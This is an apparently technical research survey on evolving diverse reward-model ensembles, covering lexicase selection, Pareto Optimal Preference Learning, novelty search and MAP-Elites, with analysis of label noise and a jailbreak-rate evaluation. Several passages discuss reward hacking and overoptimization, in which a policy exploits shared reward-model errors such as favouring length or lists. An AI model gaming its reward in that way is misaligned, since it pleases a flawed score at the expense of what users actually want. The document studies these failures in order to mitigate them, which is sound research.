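Training on an average loss is less sensitive to random errors, because they partly cancel out. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that replacing half the training labels at random lowered a reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 75.7%. But gradient descent can also memorise wrong labels. Pan and colleagues show that the wrong labels dominate the training signal where errors are likely.

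They also point out that errors are not spread evenly. Errors are more common on ambiguous prompts, and language models used as annotators may prefer long answers that are wrong. Errors that share a pattern are a bigger problem for lexicase selection than isolated ones. In a large dataset, matching one isolated error helps a hypothesis too little for it to persist. But if 5% of all labels are wrong because annotators chose the longer answer, a hypothesis that rewards length passes all of them. It could then persist just like a hypothesis that serves 5% of users, and the filter cannot distinguish the two.

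### Batches of preferences

Filtering on batches lets random labelling errors average out. *Lexicase Selection in Learning Classifier Systems* (Aenugu and Spector, 2019) introduced a version of lexicase selection that removes candidates whose accuracy on a batch is below a pass mark. If a quarter of the labels were wrong, a correct hypothesis would survive ten batches of 100 about 91% of the time with a pass mark of 65%. The paper's 90% pass mark would remove it almost every time, so the pass mark has to allow for the noise.

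Their experiments evolved if-then rules. In the noisy task, the rules had to recognise a digit from seven on-off features, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. Of the four methods tested, choosing parents in proportion to their overall fitness did best, batches did reasonably well, and plain lexicase selection did worst.

This is limited evidence about wrong labels because the noise was in the inputs, and Aenugu and Spector attribute the poor result mainly to narrow rules, most of which covered fewer than five examples. *DALex* (2024) describes batches as an improvement on noisy datasets but relies on these same experiments. *A Performance Analysis of Lexicase-Based and Traditional Selection Methods in GP* (2024) cites a further study by Sobania and Rothlauf in which batches also improved results on unseen cases.

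Random batches would remove many of the specialists that lexicase selection is meant to keep. A hypothesis that serves 5% of annotators and contradicts the rest would fail almost every batch. Spector and colleagues note that cases can be derived from the training examples in other ways. For example, developers could put each annotator's preferences in a separate batch, if the dataset records who made each judgement. If an annotator supplied 20 preferences, each with a 25% chance of being wrong, the hypothesis that matches the annotator's real views would beat its exact opposite 98.6% of the time, compared with 75% on a single preference. Batching by annotator would therefore keep consistent minority views while averaging out most mistakes.

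### Tolerance, sampling and model capacity

A tolerance gives limited protection against wrong labels. With pass-or-fail preferences, the usual formula, which sets the tolerance from the median deviation, never changes which hypotheses the filter removes. With a graded loss, the tolerance can be too small to save hypotheses that disagree with a wrong label. Suppose most hypotheses have losses spread evenly between 1.9 and 2.3 on such a label, while one has learned it and has a loss of 0.1. The tolerance is then about 0.1, so only that one survives. A large fixed tolerance would spare the others, but Shahbandegan and Dolson's results suggest that it would also make opposing specialists harder to keep.

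In their 2025 comparison of lexicase and tournament selection, Geiger and colleagues also added noise at levels up to 0.15 to the training data for the synthetic problems and tested the evolved formulas on clean data. Using only 10% of the cases in each generation narrowed the gap between training and test error in most settings, and the two methods then did equally well at every noise level. If preferences were sampled this way, a given wrong label would affect only one generation in ten, but so would a rare preference that is real. The results also may not carry over to preferences because noise in a numerical target is milder than a reversed preference.

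Limiting what evolution can change should make memorisation harder. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues evolve only the last layer of a trained network. In their 7-billion-parameter model, that layer has about 4,000 weights, enough to fit arbitrary labels on about 4,000 preferences but not on 50,000. Changing the ranking of one pair also tends to change the ranking of others, so near-copies like those in the example should be rarer. But the layer would still learn a simple pattern, such as a preference for length, because that takes little capacity.

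### Separating minority views from mistakes

Developers could also clean the data first. Pan and colleagues train a reward model that can leave out preferences whose labels conflict with those of similar texts, and it outperformed existing methods for noisy labels. But a minority's preferences also conflict in this way, so cleaning could remove data from the groups that lexicase selection is supposed to protect.

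Held-out preferences offer a better test. Geiger and colleagues (2023) used separate validation cases to score every formula that had appeared during a run, then kept the best one. This works even when the held-out labels contain random errors. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, hypotheses that are truly right 90% and 80% of the time would score about 70% and 65%, so the better one still scores higher given enough data.

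Overall accuracy is the wrong measure for an ensemble because it would eliminate specialists that serve small groups. Developers could instead check whether a specialist's advantage recurs in new data. A specialist that serves a real group should also do well on new preferences from that group, whereas one that has memorised isolated labelling mistakes should have no advantage there. Systematic errors would pass this check, since annotators who favour long answers in the training data will also favour them in the new data. Detecting those errors requires labels from people who don't share the bias, such as experts with time to check each answer.

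## Pareto Optimal Preference Learning

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues have tested lexicase selection on conflicting preferences more directly than anyone else. Their method, Pareto Optimal Preference Learning (POPL), evolves a set of reward functions or policies that should include a good one for each group of annotators, even though the data don't record group membership. The paper index ML Anthology lists the work as a 2024 NeurIPS workshop paper. In the 2024 abstract, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues claimed better results than existing methods only for sets of reward functions, but they extended the claim to policies in their 2025 revision.

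### What hidden context covers

POPL takes its problem from Siththaranjan and colleagues, who write the value of an output as u(a, z). Here a is the output, and z is the hidden context, which the reward model cannot see. The share of judgements that favour a over b is an average over z:

P(a preferred to b) = average over z of: 1 if u(a, z) > u(b, z), ½ if they are equal, 0 otherwise

The variable z can stand for the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed, a fact only they knew (such as the date), or a momentary lapse of judgement. Hidden context therefore includes random error as well as lasting disagreement, so a method that preserved all of it would also preserve mistakes.

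Random error alone usually does little harm to a pooled ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training still ranks outputs by their average value if hidden context adds to each output's value a random amount drawn independently from the same well-behaved distribution. The ranking can go wrong when people disagree more about some outputs than about others, as they did about the Pell Grant.

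No method can always recover average values from comparisons alone. Suppose half of the annotators value b at 3 points more than a, and the rest value it at 1 point less. The votes split evenly, and b is better by 1 point on average. If the first half instead value b at 1 point more and the rest at 3 points less, the votes still split evenly, but a is better by 1 point on average.

### Predicting a spread of scores

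Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, predicts a spread of scores for each output instead of a single score. In the mean-and-variance version, the network returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the predicted probability that a beats b is

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. The model can learn σ from votes because some voting patterns need a wide spread. If half of the annotators reject an output even when the alternative is very poor, no narrow spread fits the data. A categorical version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores instead of using a normal distribution.

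The method detected hidden context in a real dataset, HH-RLHF, which mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the share of variation in scores that came from differences between outputs rather than from the spread around each output's mean. With the mean-and-variance version of the method, that share was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for both together.

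Developers can use the spread to choose outputs cautiously, by ranking them on a low percentile of their predicted scores. Suppose a safe answer has a mean score of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while a harmful but helpful answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The harmful answer ranks higher by mean, but the safe answer ranks higher by 1st percentile, with 0.03 compared with −1.33.

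Because the model predicts each output's spread separately, it does not record which scores come from the same people. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues show why this matters in tasks with several steps. In a simple version of their example, one group gives 1 point each to states A and B and none to C, while the other group gives 1 point to C only. A route through A and B gives the first group 2 points and the second group none, while a route through B and C gives each group 1 point. But each state alone is worth 1 point to half of the people and 0 to the other half, so distributional preference learning cannot tell the fair route from the unfair one. Learning a complete reward function for each group solves this, because each route can then be scored separately for each group. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues acknowledge that the problem doesn't arise when each preference compares single outputs,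 as is common in chatbot training.

### Sampling hypotheses by likelihood

Bayesian reward extrapolation does keep complete reward functions. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, pretrain a network and then freeze everything except its last layer. A reward is then w · φ, where φ is the list of features that the frozen network computes and w is the list of last-layer weights. Given the preferences, the probability of w is proportional to

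P(w) · Π σ(β · (r(preferred) − r(other)))

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, P(w) is the probability assigned to w before seeing any data, β is the assumed reliability of the labels, and the product runs over all preferences. A Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) sampler explores the weights by a random walk, proposing a small random change at each step. It accepts the change if the new weights are more probable, and otherwise with a probability equal to the ratio of the new weights' probability to the old weights' probability. Since the features are fixed, each step needs only arithmetic on stored numbers, and the sampler drew 100,000 reward functions in five minutes on a laptop.

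Brown and colleagues wanted to put a lower bound on how well a policy performs when nobody knows the true reward, and to detect reward hacking. Their samples represent uncertainty about a single true reward, so they vary less as data accumulate. If two hypotheses start out equally probable and one has an average loss 0.001 lower on 50,000 preferences, it becomes e^50 (about 5 × 10²¹) times as probable as the other. A hypothesis that fits only one group usually has a higher average loss than a compromise between groups, so with that much data the sampler will almost never keep it.

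### The evolutionary loop

POPL replaces the likelihood with lexicase selection:

1. Create a population of random hypotheses.
2. For each place in the next generation, shuffle the preferences and use the lexicase filter to choose a parent.
3. Add Gaussian noise to the weights of every chosen parent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of generations, or until average performance stops improving.

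When preferences conflict, different shuffles favour different groups. In all four experiments, the noise changed only the last layer. POPL and Bayesian reward extrapolation thus make similar random changes to the same kind of weights but differ in which changes they keep.

A side effect of step 3 is that the final hypotheses are not filtered in their final form, because the published pseudocode adds noise to every parent and ends the run after a round of noise.

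### When the theorem holds

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues justify the method with their Theorem 1, under which each group's best policy is Pareto-optimal among all possible policies on everyone's preferences if the labels contain no noise. Whether the theorem is true depends on the definition of Pareto-optimality.

A policy is ordinarily called Pareto-optimal if no other policy does at least as well on every preference and better on at least one. The paper's Definition 2 is stricter, because the policy must pass some preference that no other policy in the comparison set passes. Any policy that meets Definition 2 is also Pareto-optimal in the ordinary sense, since no other policy can match it on that preference. The reverse does not hold. If X passes preferences 1 and 2, Y passes 2 and 3, and Z passes 1 and 3, then all three are Pareto-optimal in the ordinary sense, and lexicase selection picks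 each in a third of draws. But none of them meets Definition 2, because each preference is passed by two policies.

Nothing meets Definition 2 when the comparison set contains all possible policies. A policy passes a preference if it makes the preferred segment (a short stretch of behaviour) more probable than the other. Changing the policy's probabilities very slightly doesn't change which segment is more probable, so countless other policies pass the same preference. Theorem 1 is therefore false under Definition 2.

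The proof in the appendix uses ordinary dominance instead. It assumes that a rival does at least as well as the group's optimal policy on every preference, and concludes that the rival would then be the group's optimal policy. This argument requires two more conditions.

One condition is that every group has judged every pair in the data. Suppose left-handed people compared only A with B and chose A, while right-handed people compared only C with D and chose C. Left-handed people prefer D to C, but the data doesn't include that preference, so their true reward function passes only one of the two recorded preferences. A hypothesis that ranks A above B and C above D passes both, so it dominates the true one. If left-handed people had also judged C against D, any hypothesis that agreed with all their judgements would have failed the right-handed group's preference, so their true function would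 have been Pareto-optimal. Most preference datasets do not meet this condition, because each annotator judges only a small share of the pairs.

The other condition is that the policy ranks segments as the group does, which an optimal policy might not do. A policy that always takes the best of three routes gives the other two a probability of zero, so it doesn't satisfy the group's preference for the second-best route over the worst. A policy that takes the routes, from best to worst, 90%, 9% and 1% of the time satisfies all three preferences, so it dominates the optimal policy. This problem doesn't affect reward functions, because a group's true reward function ranks everything as the group does. It doesn't affect the policy experiments either, because the researchers labelled each pair by which segment was more probable under a policy trained for the group.

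Theorem 1 therefore holds for reward functions under the ordinary definition of Pareto-optimality, provided the labels contain no errors and every group has judged every pair.

A Pareto-optimal hypothesis may not match any group's preferences. Suppose two groups judge the same ten pairs and disagree on every one. A sufficiently flexible model can match either group on each pair, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. All of them are Pareto-optimal, but only two match a real group on all ten pairs. Nothing in lexicase selection favours those two, so POPL depends on the model's limited capacity. A last layer with a few thousand weights may fit one consistent point of view more easily than an arbitrary mixture.

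Anonymous preferences cannot fully determine which groups exist. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that infinitely many mixtures of annotators could have produced the same shares of votes. In a hypothetical case, two equal groups disagree about both length and tone, and each recorded pair of answers differs in only one of these. The votes on every pair split evenly whether one group likes short, formal answers and the other long, casual ones, or one likes short, casual answers and the other long, formal ones.

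*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves a related result for a single comparison. An even split could come from two groups with fixed and opposite views, from people who answer at random, or from people who have no preference but must choose. Asking the same annotator twice identifies the fixed views. If the two groups are equal in size and consistent, two annotators disagree half the time, but each annotator always gives the same answer. If everyone answers at random, two answers differ half the time, whether they come from one annotator or two. To identify people without a preference, the survey has to let them say so.

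### Simulated groups

The smallest experiment uses a test from Siththaranjan and colleagues in which each output a is a number from 0 to 1. Everyone values outputs below 0.8 at a. At 0.8 and above, half of the annotators value an output at 2a and the other half value it at 0. The Borda count, which standard training follows, ranks these disputed outputs equal to outputs between 0.35 and 0.45, which is wrong for both groups.

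POPL evolved 100 hypotheses for 100 generations, and Bayesian reward extrapolation took 10,000 sampling steps. The researchers then picked a reward function for each group using a small set of that group's preferences, equal to 2% of the training set. POPL produced a suitable function for each group, but Bayesian reward extrapolation produced one only for the group that liked the disputed outputs. Its function for the other group did not rank those outputs below the rest. POPL finds its hypotheses without group labels, but matching a hypothesis to a group still requires a few labelled preferences from that group.

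The second experiment evolved policies in Minigrid, a simple grid world. An agent had to reach a goal through one of two doors, and each group preferred a different door. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues compared POPL with contrastive preference learning, which uses gradient descent to train a policy directly on preferences. They repeated this gradient training on the last layer of 500 copies of one network, which had first learned to imitate demonstrations. They gave both methods about the same running time and kept the ten best policies for each group. Between them, POPL's policies used both doors, while repeated gradient training produced no suitable policies for one of the groups.

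That is to be expected from 500 copies with the same starting network, data and pooled loss. Repeating ordinary gradient training did not separate the two groups, but this is little evidence about whether gradient methods that reward differences between members would.

The third experiment used Metaworld, a set of simulated robot arm tasks such as pressing a button. One group disliked fast joint movements and the other disliked delay, and each weighted the other's concern a hundredth as much as its own. POPL used batches of 256 preferences and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 10 random seeds, its best policy for each group tended to outperform the best from repeated gradient training. POPL also tended to find a better compromise policy, the one that served both groups best.

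These results depend on picking the best member for each group, which favours a varied population even if most of its members are poor. This is a fair test when a user will choose one policy, but it is less informative about an ensemble that combines all its members' scores.

### The language model experiment

The fourth experiment is the closest to a reward model ensemble. It started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 reward model that Siththaranjan and colleagues had trained on HH-RLHF. They had found that the type of prompt showed whether annotators were judging helpfulness or harmlessness, so they hid this by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the original annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

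POPL evolved 1,000 last layers for 100 generations, which took less than an hour on one GPU. The researchers then drew 100 of the final 1,000 layers at random. The standard version uses the mean of those 100 layers' scores, and the cautious version uses the 10th percentile.

Each pair in the test has one safe and one harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt, which is written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the harmful answer a higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues had 187 pairs, and all the percentages in the table are consistent with that number. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary pairs in which the model gives a higher score to the answer that annotators found more helpful.

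| Method | Jailbreak rate | Harmful answers preferred, out of 187 | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 25.1% | 47 | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance distributional | 30.5% | 57 | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance distributional, cautious | 20.3% | 38 | 66.4% |
| Categorical distributional | 32.1% | 60 | 66.2% |
| Categorical distributional, cautious | 13.4% | 25 | 66.2% |
| Bayesian reward extrapolation | 28.3% | 53 | 67.5% |
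| Bayesian reward extrapolation, cautious | 27.8% | 52 | 50.4% |
| POPL | 17.6% | 33 | 66.1% |
| POPL, cautious | 15.0% | 28 | 65.7% |

Standard POPL scored the harmful answer higher in 14 fewer pairs than the standard reward model did. If the two samples were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would be about −1 to 16 percentage points. Both models scored the same pairs, so a paired test might give a narrower interval, depending on which pairs each model got wrong. Cautious POPL did slightly worse than cautious categorical learning, by three pairs. The two also differed in how cautious they were, since Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 1st percentile.

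POPL's helpfulness accuracy was 2.1 points lower than the standard model's, so part of its gain may come from giving harmlessness more weight. A reward model trained only on harmlessness labels had a jailbreak rate of 3.7% and a helpfulness accuracy of 49.5%. Switching at random between that model and the standard one, just often enough to lose 2.1 points of helpfulness accuracy, would cut the jailbreak rate by about 2.4 points. POPL cut it by 7.5 points for the same loss. Nobody has compared POPL with a single model trained on a larger share of harmlessness labels.

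The result for standard POPL also does not show that keeping many hypotheses helped. All 100 members apply their own weights wᵢ to the same frozen features φ, so their mean score is

(1/100) · Σ (wᵢ · φ) = w̄ · φ

where w̄ is the average of the 100 sets of weights. Apart from a constant, this is the score of one ordinary reward model with w̄ as its last layer. Evolution found a last layer that resisted these jailbreaks better than the standard one, but a single model could use it just as well. Only the cautious version makes use of disagreement between members, and it avoided five more harmful choices.

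The cautious version also has a problem with scale. Lexicase selection checks only which answer scores higher, so members can score on different scales. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues subtract each member's median score over the training data. This removes a constant that applies to every answer, but not one that varies between prompts, and it doesn't make the gaps between scores comparable across members. A low percentile can then depend on these arbitrary differences, as the minimum can in a gradient ensemble.

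Cautious Bayesian reward extrapolation may have the same problem, since its helpfulness accuracy fell almost to chance. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues attribute its poor results to the Bradley-Terry likelihood, which handles conflicting preferences badly. The 200,000 random steps may also have been too few to explore a layer with about 4,000 weights.

### Conditions the experiments did not cover

Each of the four experiments had two hidden groups or two objectives, and neither was a small minority. Specialists for groups this large should easily pass the survival threshold, so the experiments hardly tested whether POPL can keep a small minority's hypothesis. The cautious version might not protect such a group either, because if only 5 of the 100 members represent it, they can all give an answer a very low score without much effect on the 10th percentile.

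The gradient baselines were also easy to beat on diversity, because neither repeated contrastive training nor standard reward model training encourages members to differ. *MiCRo* (2025), which trains a mixture of Bradley-Terry models for hidden subgroups, would be a stronger baseline.

The largest gap is that nobody optimised a policy against the evolved reward functions, so the experiments don't test overoptimization. In Minigrid and Metaworld, POPL evolved policies from preferences without a reward model. In the language model experiment, the ensemble only scored answers that chatbots had already written. The jailbreak rate measures how the ensemble handles a known conflict between two objectives, but not what happens when best-of-n or reinforcement learning searches for outputs that the ensemble overrates.

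The members found by such a search may well share errors, because they all use features from one fine-tuned network. The members of the gradient ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues studied had less in common, since each had a separately fine-tuned network. If the features don't distinguish a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, no last layer can. Different last layers could still correct errors that come from how a model weighs its features, such as giving length too much importance. To find out how far the members share errors, researchers would have to measure how correlated those errors are on outputs from an optimised policy, which Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues did not do.

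### Follow-up work

No independent replication of POPL appears to exist, but several later projects use related ideas. *EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) evolves the language model itself, using a population of 32 small sets of added weights. It selects for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty by non-dominated sorting, and keeps an archive of varied solutions. Over 30 runs, the evolved models covered a median of 82.5% of preference categories, compared with 70.0% for ORPO, a gradient method, and the two methods scored almost the same on RewardBench (75.5% and 75.0%). Guo and colleagues defined all three objectives in advance, so their experiment does not test whether evolution can find groups that nobody has labelled.

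*MGPO* (2026) uses epsilon-lexicase selection in reinforcement learning for protein models. Its cases are the separate components of the reward and a measure of novelty, rather than individual preferences. The algorithm removes each selected candidate from the pool before the next draw, so no candidate can be selected more than once. POPL does not do this, so its final population could include many near-copies of one parent.

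*EGGROLL-IPO*, by Lamerton, Sarkar and colleagues, uses evolution strategies, which estimate a useful direction of change from many random variations of one model. Each computer needs to return only one number for its variation, so different computers can judge by different people's preferences.

Halpern and colleagues, whose later work is closest to POPL's aim, went back to gradient descent. They also learn a set of reward functions without annotator identities, but they train each new member on the disagreement that the earlier members fail to explain. They want the share of members that prefer an answer to match the share of annotators who do. On four datasets, two to four members were enough to match the annotators' votes more closely than any single reward function that always sides with the majority could. The method needs several annotators to judge each pair, whereas POPL can work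 with one judgement per pair.

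## Novelty search and MAP-Elites applied to reward functions

Lexicase selection can favour one reward hypothesis over another only if they differ on the recorded preferences. Novelty search and MAP-Elites compare candidates by their behaviour, which can include their scores on outputs that nobody has judged. Both methods can therefore distinguish hypotheses that fit the preferences equally well, such as one that rewards correctness and one that rewards length.

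### Rewarding new behaviour

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced novelty search in 2008 and gave a fuller account of it in 2011. The method needs a behaviour descriptor, a list of numbers that records what a candidate does. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance from the k candidates that behave most like it:

novelty(x) = (1/k) · Σ distance(x, nᵢ)

The neighbours n₁ to nₖ come from the current population and from an archive of earlier candidates. A candidate enters the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold, and the archive makes the search less likely to return to behaviours it has already explored. The most novel candidates become parents. Success doesn't affect selection, although someone still has to check whether a candidate has reached the goal.

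Lehman and Stanley designed novelty search for deceptive problems, in which the obvious measure of progress leads away from the solution. In their main example, a small neural network steers a simulated robot through a maze, with a fixed time to reach the goal. Selecting robots by how close they finish to the goal favours those that get stuck in dead ends near it. Novelty search describes each robot by its final position and favours those that finish where few others have.

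On a hard maze, novelty search found a solution in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 for selection on closeness and 4 for random selection. On an easier maze, novelty search and selection on closeness both succeeded in every run, but novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average and selection on closeness needed 56,334.

Novelty search's success on the hard maze depended on the maze's outer walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, robots could reach new positions just by wandering into the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, while selection for closeness to the goal solved it in 2.

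### Novelty without accuracy

The set of possible reward functions resembles the maze without its outer walls, because a function can be new without being any good. Suppose the descriptor is the correlation between a function's scores and answer length, and the population has functions at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. With k = 2, a new function at 0.25 has a novelty of 0.05, while one at −0.9 has a novelty of 1.05. Novelty search selects the function at −0.9 even if it ranks answers no better than chance.

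Using the recorded preferences as the descriptor would be worse. If a hypothesis ranks 90 of 100 preferences correctly, just multiplying its scores by −1 reverses every ranking. The reversed hypothesis is as far from the original as possible, but it ranks only 10 preferences correctly. An ensemble of the two would give every output a mean score of zero.

Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, point out that pure novelty search lacks any notion of quality. The first quality-diversity algorithm, novelty search with local competition, rewards a candidate both for novelty and for doing better than others that behave similarly. The competition has to be local because competition among all candidates would draw the search back to whichever behaviours scored best.

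For reward models, developers could instead set a minimum accuracy, such as 65%, and bar any hypothesis below it from becoming a parent. This would limit the search somewhat as the maze's outer walls do, but improving a hypothesis from 66% to 72% would not in itself make it more likely to be selected.

### How MAP-Elites fills a grid

Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published MAP-Elites in 2015. As Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues describe it, the algorithm takes these steps:

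1. Divide the range of possible behaviours into a grid of empty cells.
2. Create some random candidates, measure the quality and behaviour of each, and put each in the cell that matches its behaviour. If two candidates belong in the same cell, keep the better one.
3. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a randomly changed copy of its candidate.
4. Measure the copy's quality and behaviour.
5. If the copy's cell is empty, put the copy there. If not, keep whichever candidate is better.
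6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the computing budget runs out.

A copy's behaviour is unknown until it is measured, so the copy can land far from its parent. This is often useful. In an example from Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, settings that make a six-legged robot turn right are useless for walking forward but promising for turning right.

MAP-Elites also has no survival threshold like the one that limits lexicase selection. A specialist stays in its cell until a better candidate with similar behaviour replaces it, even if it rarely becomes a parent.

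But a large grid spreads the search across many candidates. With 10,000 occupied cells, each candidate becomes a parent about once in 10,000 steps. Some versions more often select candidates whose recent offspring earned a place in the grid. The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of axes. With ten intervals per axis, two axes give 100 cells and six give a million. A common remedy is to divide the space into a fixed number of equal-volume regions, however many axes there are.

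Researchers usually report coverage, which is the share of cells that contain a candidate, and the QD-score, which is the total quality of all the candidates in the grid. The QD-score, which Pugh and colleagues use as their benchmark measure, therefore rises when the search fills an empty cell or replaces a candidate with a better one.

### A design for reward models

The candidates could be last layers on top of one frozen language model, as in Pareto Optimal Preference Learning. Quality could be accuracy on held-out preferences. Testing a new last layer takes little computation, so a search could try millions of them.

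The descriptor is harder to choose. It could measure how sensitive a hypothesis is to a known feature, for example by the correlation between its scores and length among answers to the same prompt. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so hypotheses on different scales remain comparable.

Another option is a probe set, a fixed collection of outputs on which hypotheses are likely to disagree. Suppose one pair contains a short correct answer and a long wrong one, and another contains a hesitant correct answer and a confident wrong one, with no other relevant differences. The descriptor records whether a hypothesis prefers the wrong answer in each pair. A hypothesis that rewards correctness prefers neither wrong answer, one that rewards length prefers only the long one, and one that rewards a confident tone prefers only the confident one. The three therefore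 belong in different cells.

Probe pairs need no labels, since the grid keeps hypotheses on both sides of each disagreement. They can therefore include outputs from a policy that has already been optimised. But 20 yes-or-no probes would give more than a million cells, so developers would have to compress a large probe set into a few numbers.

The most direct descriptor is the behaviour of a policy trained on the hypothesis, such as how often its answers contain lists. This can reveal habits that appear only under optimisation, but it requires a training run for every candidate. A substitute that needs less compute is to take the answer each hypothesis scores highest among 64 stored answers to each prompt, and compute the descriptor from those answers.

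Pugh and colleagues found that the descriptor also affects how well the search works. They call a descriptor aligned with quality if finding new behaviours tends to lead to better candidates. A robot's final position is aligned, because a robot that keeps reaching new places will eventually reach the exit. Sensitivity to length is not aligned, because a hypothesis that ignores length may be excellent or useless. A search with a poorly aligned descriptor can miss the best solutions. They address this by guiding the search with several descriptors at once, including an aligned one.

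### Filling a small grid

In this invented example, the axes are the correlations of a hypothesis's scores with length and with a confident tone. A correlation below 0.2 is low, one from 0.2 to 0.5 is medium, and one above 0.5 is high. Eight hypotheses arrive in order.

| Hypothesis | Length | Tone | Held-out accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 68% | Fills an empty cell |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 66% | Fills an empty cell |
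| C | 0.7 | 0.0 | 71% | Replaces A |
| D | 0.3 | 0.3 | 64% | Fills an empty cell |
| E | 0.1 | 0.1 | 62% | Fills an empty cell |
| F | 0.35 | 0.4 | 63% | Loses to D |
| G | 0.0 | 0.1 | 69% | Replaces E |
| H | 0.6 | 0.6 | 72% | Fills an empty cell |

The grid then looks like this:

| | Low tone | Medium tone | High tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low length | G, 69% | empty | B, 66% |
| Medium length | empty | D, 64% | empty |
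| High length | C, 71% | empty | H, 72% |

Selection on accuracy alone would return H, which rewards both length and confidence. The grid also keeps G, which rewards neither and is only three points less accurate.

Coverage is 5/9, or 56%, and the QD-score is 3.42. Filling the four empty cells with hypotheses that guess at random would raise the QD-score to 5.42 without adding anything useful. Subtracting 0.5, the accuracy of guessing, from each hypothesis's quality solves this, because the score is then 0.92 with or without those four hypotheses.

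The accuracies recorded in the grid would also tend to be too high, because each cell keeps the highest-scoring of many hypotheses. Suppose 1,000 hypotheses, each with a true accuracy of 70%, compete for one cell, and each is tested on 1,000 held-out preferences. If their test results varied independently, the winner would score about 74.7% on average. Related hypotheses get similar results, so the actual overestimate would be smaller. Developers would still need fresh preferences to measure the accuracy of the final ensemble members.

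Averaging the five hypotheses would probably not remove the preference for length either, because their correlations with length average 0.34. The errors would cancel only if some hypotheses undervalued length as much as others overvalued it, and developers may not know how much length should count.

### Errors that the axes miss

All five hypotheses could also reward bulleted lists. The grid has no axis for lists, so it does not protect a hypothesis that scores them correctly. Held-out accuracy would not expose the error either if lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, as they were in the assistant data that Eisenstein and colleagues studied. A policy optimised against the five hypotheses could learn to write lists everywhere, and all five would score its answers highly.

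Competition within cells can even spread such an error. If rewarding lists raised held-out accuracy by half a percentage point, a copy of G that rewarded lists would score 69.5% and replace G. The same could happen in every other cell. A longer search would then make the error more common while coverage and the QD-score improved.

Suppose length and tone account for 40% of each member's error variance, and the grid makes this part independent between members. If the other 60% comes from errors that all members share, the correlation between their errors is still 0.6. Under the formula for the effective number of members, five members are then equivalent to only 1.47 independent ones, and adding cells cannot raise this above 1.67.

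### Learning the axes from people

One reply is that developers do not have to name the axes in advance. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, learn them from judgements of similarity. An evaluator sees three solutions and decides whether the second or the third is more like the first. A model maps each solution to a point z with a few coordinates, which become the axes of the grid. If the evaluator chooses the second solution, training minimises

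max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

where D is the distance between two points and m is a margin. The loss is zero once the third solution is farther from the first than the second is by at least m. As the search finds better solutions, the researchers collect new judgements about them, update the model and rebuild the grid.

Ding and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that had to reach as many positions as possible and on a robot in a maze. In both tasks the true axes were the positions reached, and the team used these to simulate the human judgements. The table shows QD-scores on a scale from 0 to 100, all measured on a grid with the true axes. The unsupervised column gives the best score from four methods that derive axes from the data without judgements.

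| Solutions counted | Unsupervised | Judgements collected once | Judgements updated | True axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, all solutions found | 53.0 | 54.5 | 72.5 | 74.8 |
| Robot arm, final archive | 18.3 | 31.8 | 56.4 | 74.8 |
| Maze, all solutions found | 40.0 | 35.6 | 42.0 | 42.7 |
| Maze, final archive | 22.9 | 23.7 | 22.5 | 42.7 |

With updated judgements, the search found nearly as much variety as it did with the true axes. But the final archive lost part of that variety on the robot arm and almost half of it in the maze, because solutions that differed on the true axes shared a cell on the learned ones. An ensemble drawn from the final archive would also be less varied. Developers could avoid this by saving every candidate, since a million last layers with 4,000 weights each take up about 16 gigabytes. They could then sort the candidates again whenever someone noticed a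 new bias.

The third task was to generate varied images from a text prompt. A model trained on real human judgements supplied the comparisons. In a blind study with 50 participants, people preferred the method's images in 58.4% of responses and the highest-scoring images from ordinary sampling in 31.9%. They judged the method's images more diverse in 66.7% of responses and the ordinary samples more diverse in 24.8%. These results suggest that learned axes can capture differences that people notice and value but nobody has defined.

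For reward models, evaluators could compare the answers that different hypotheses select. Some would probably notice that one hypothesis keeps selecting lists, and the use of lists could become an axis without anyone having planned it. But if every hypothesis rewards lists, all the selected answers will contain them, and comparing the answers for similarity cannot reveal the problem. Similarly, if evaluators cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, they will judge the two to be similar, and the learned axes will put the hypotheses that selected them in the same cell.

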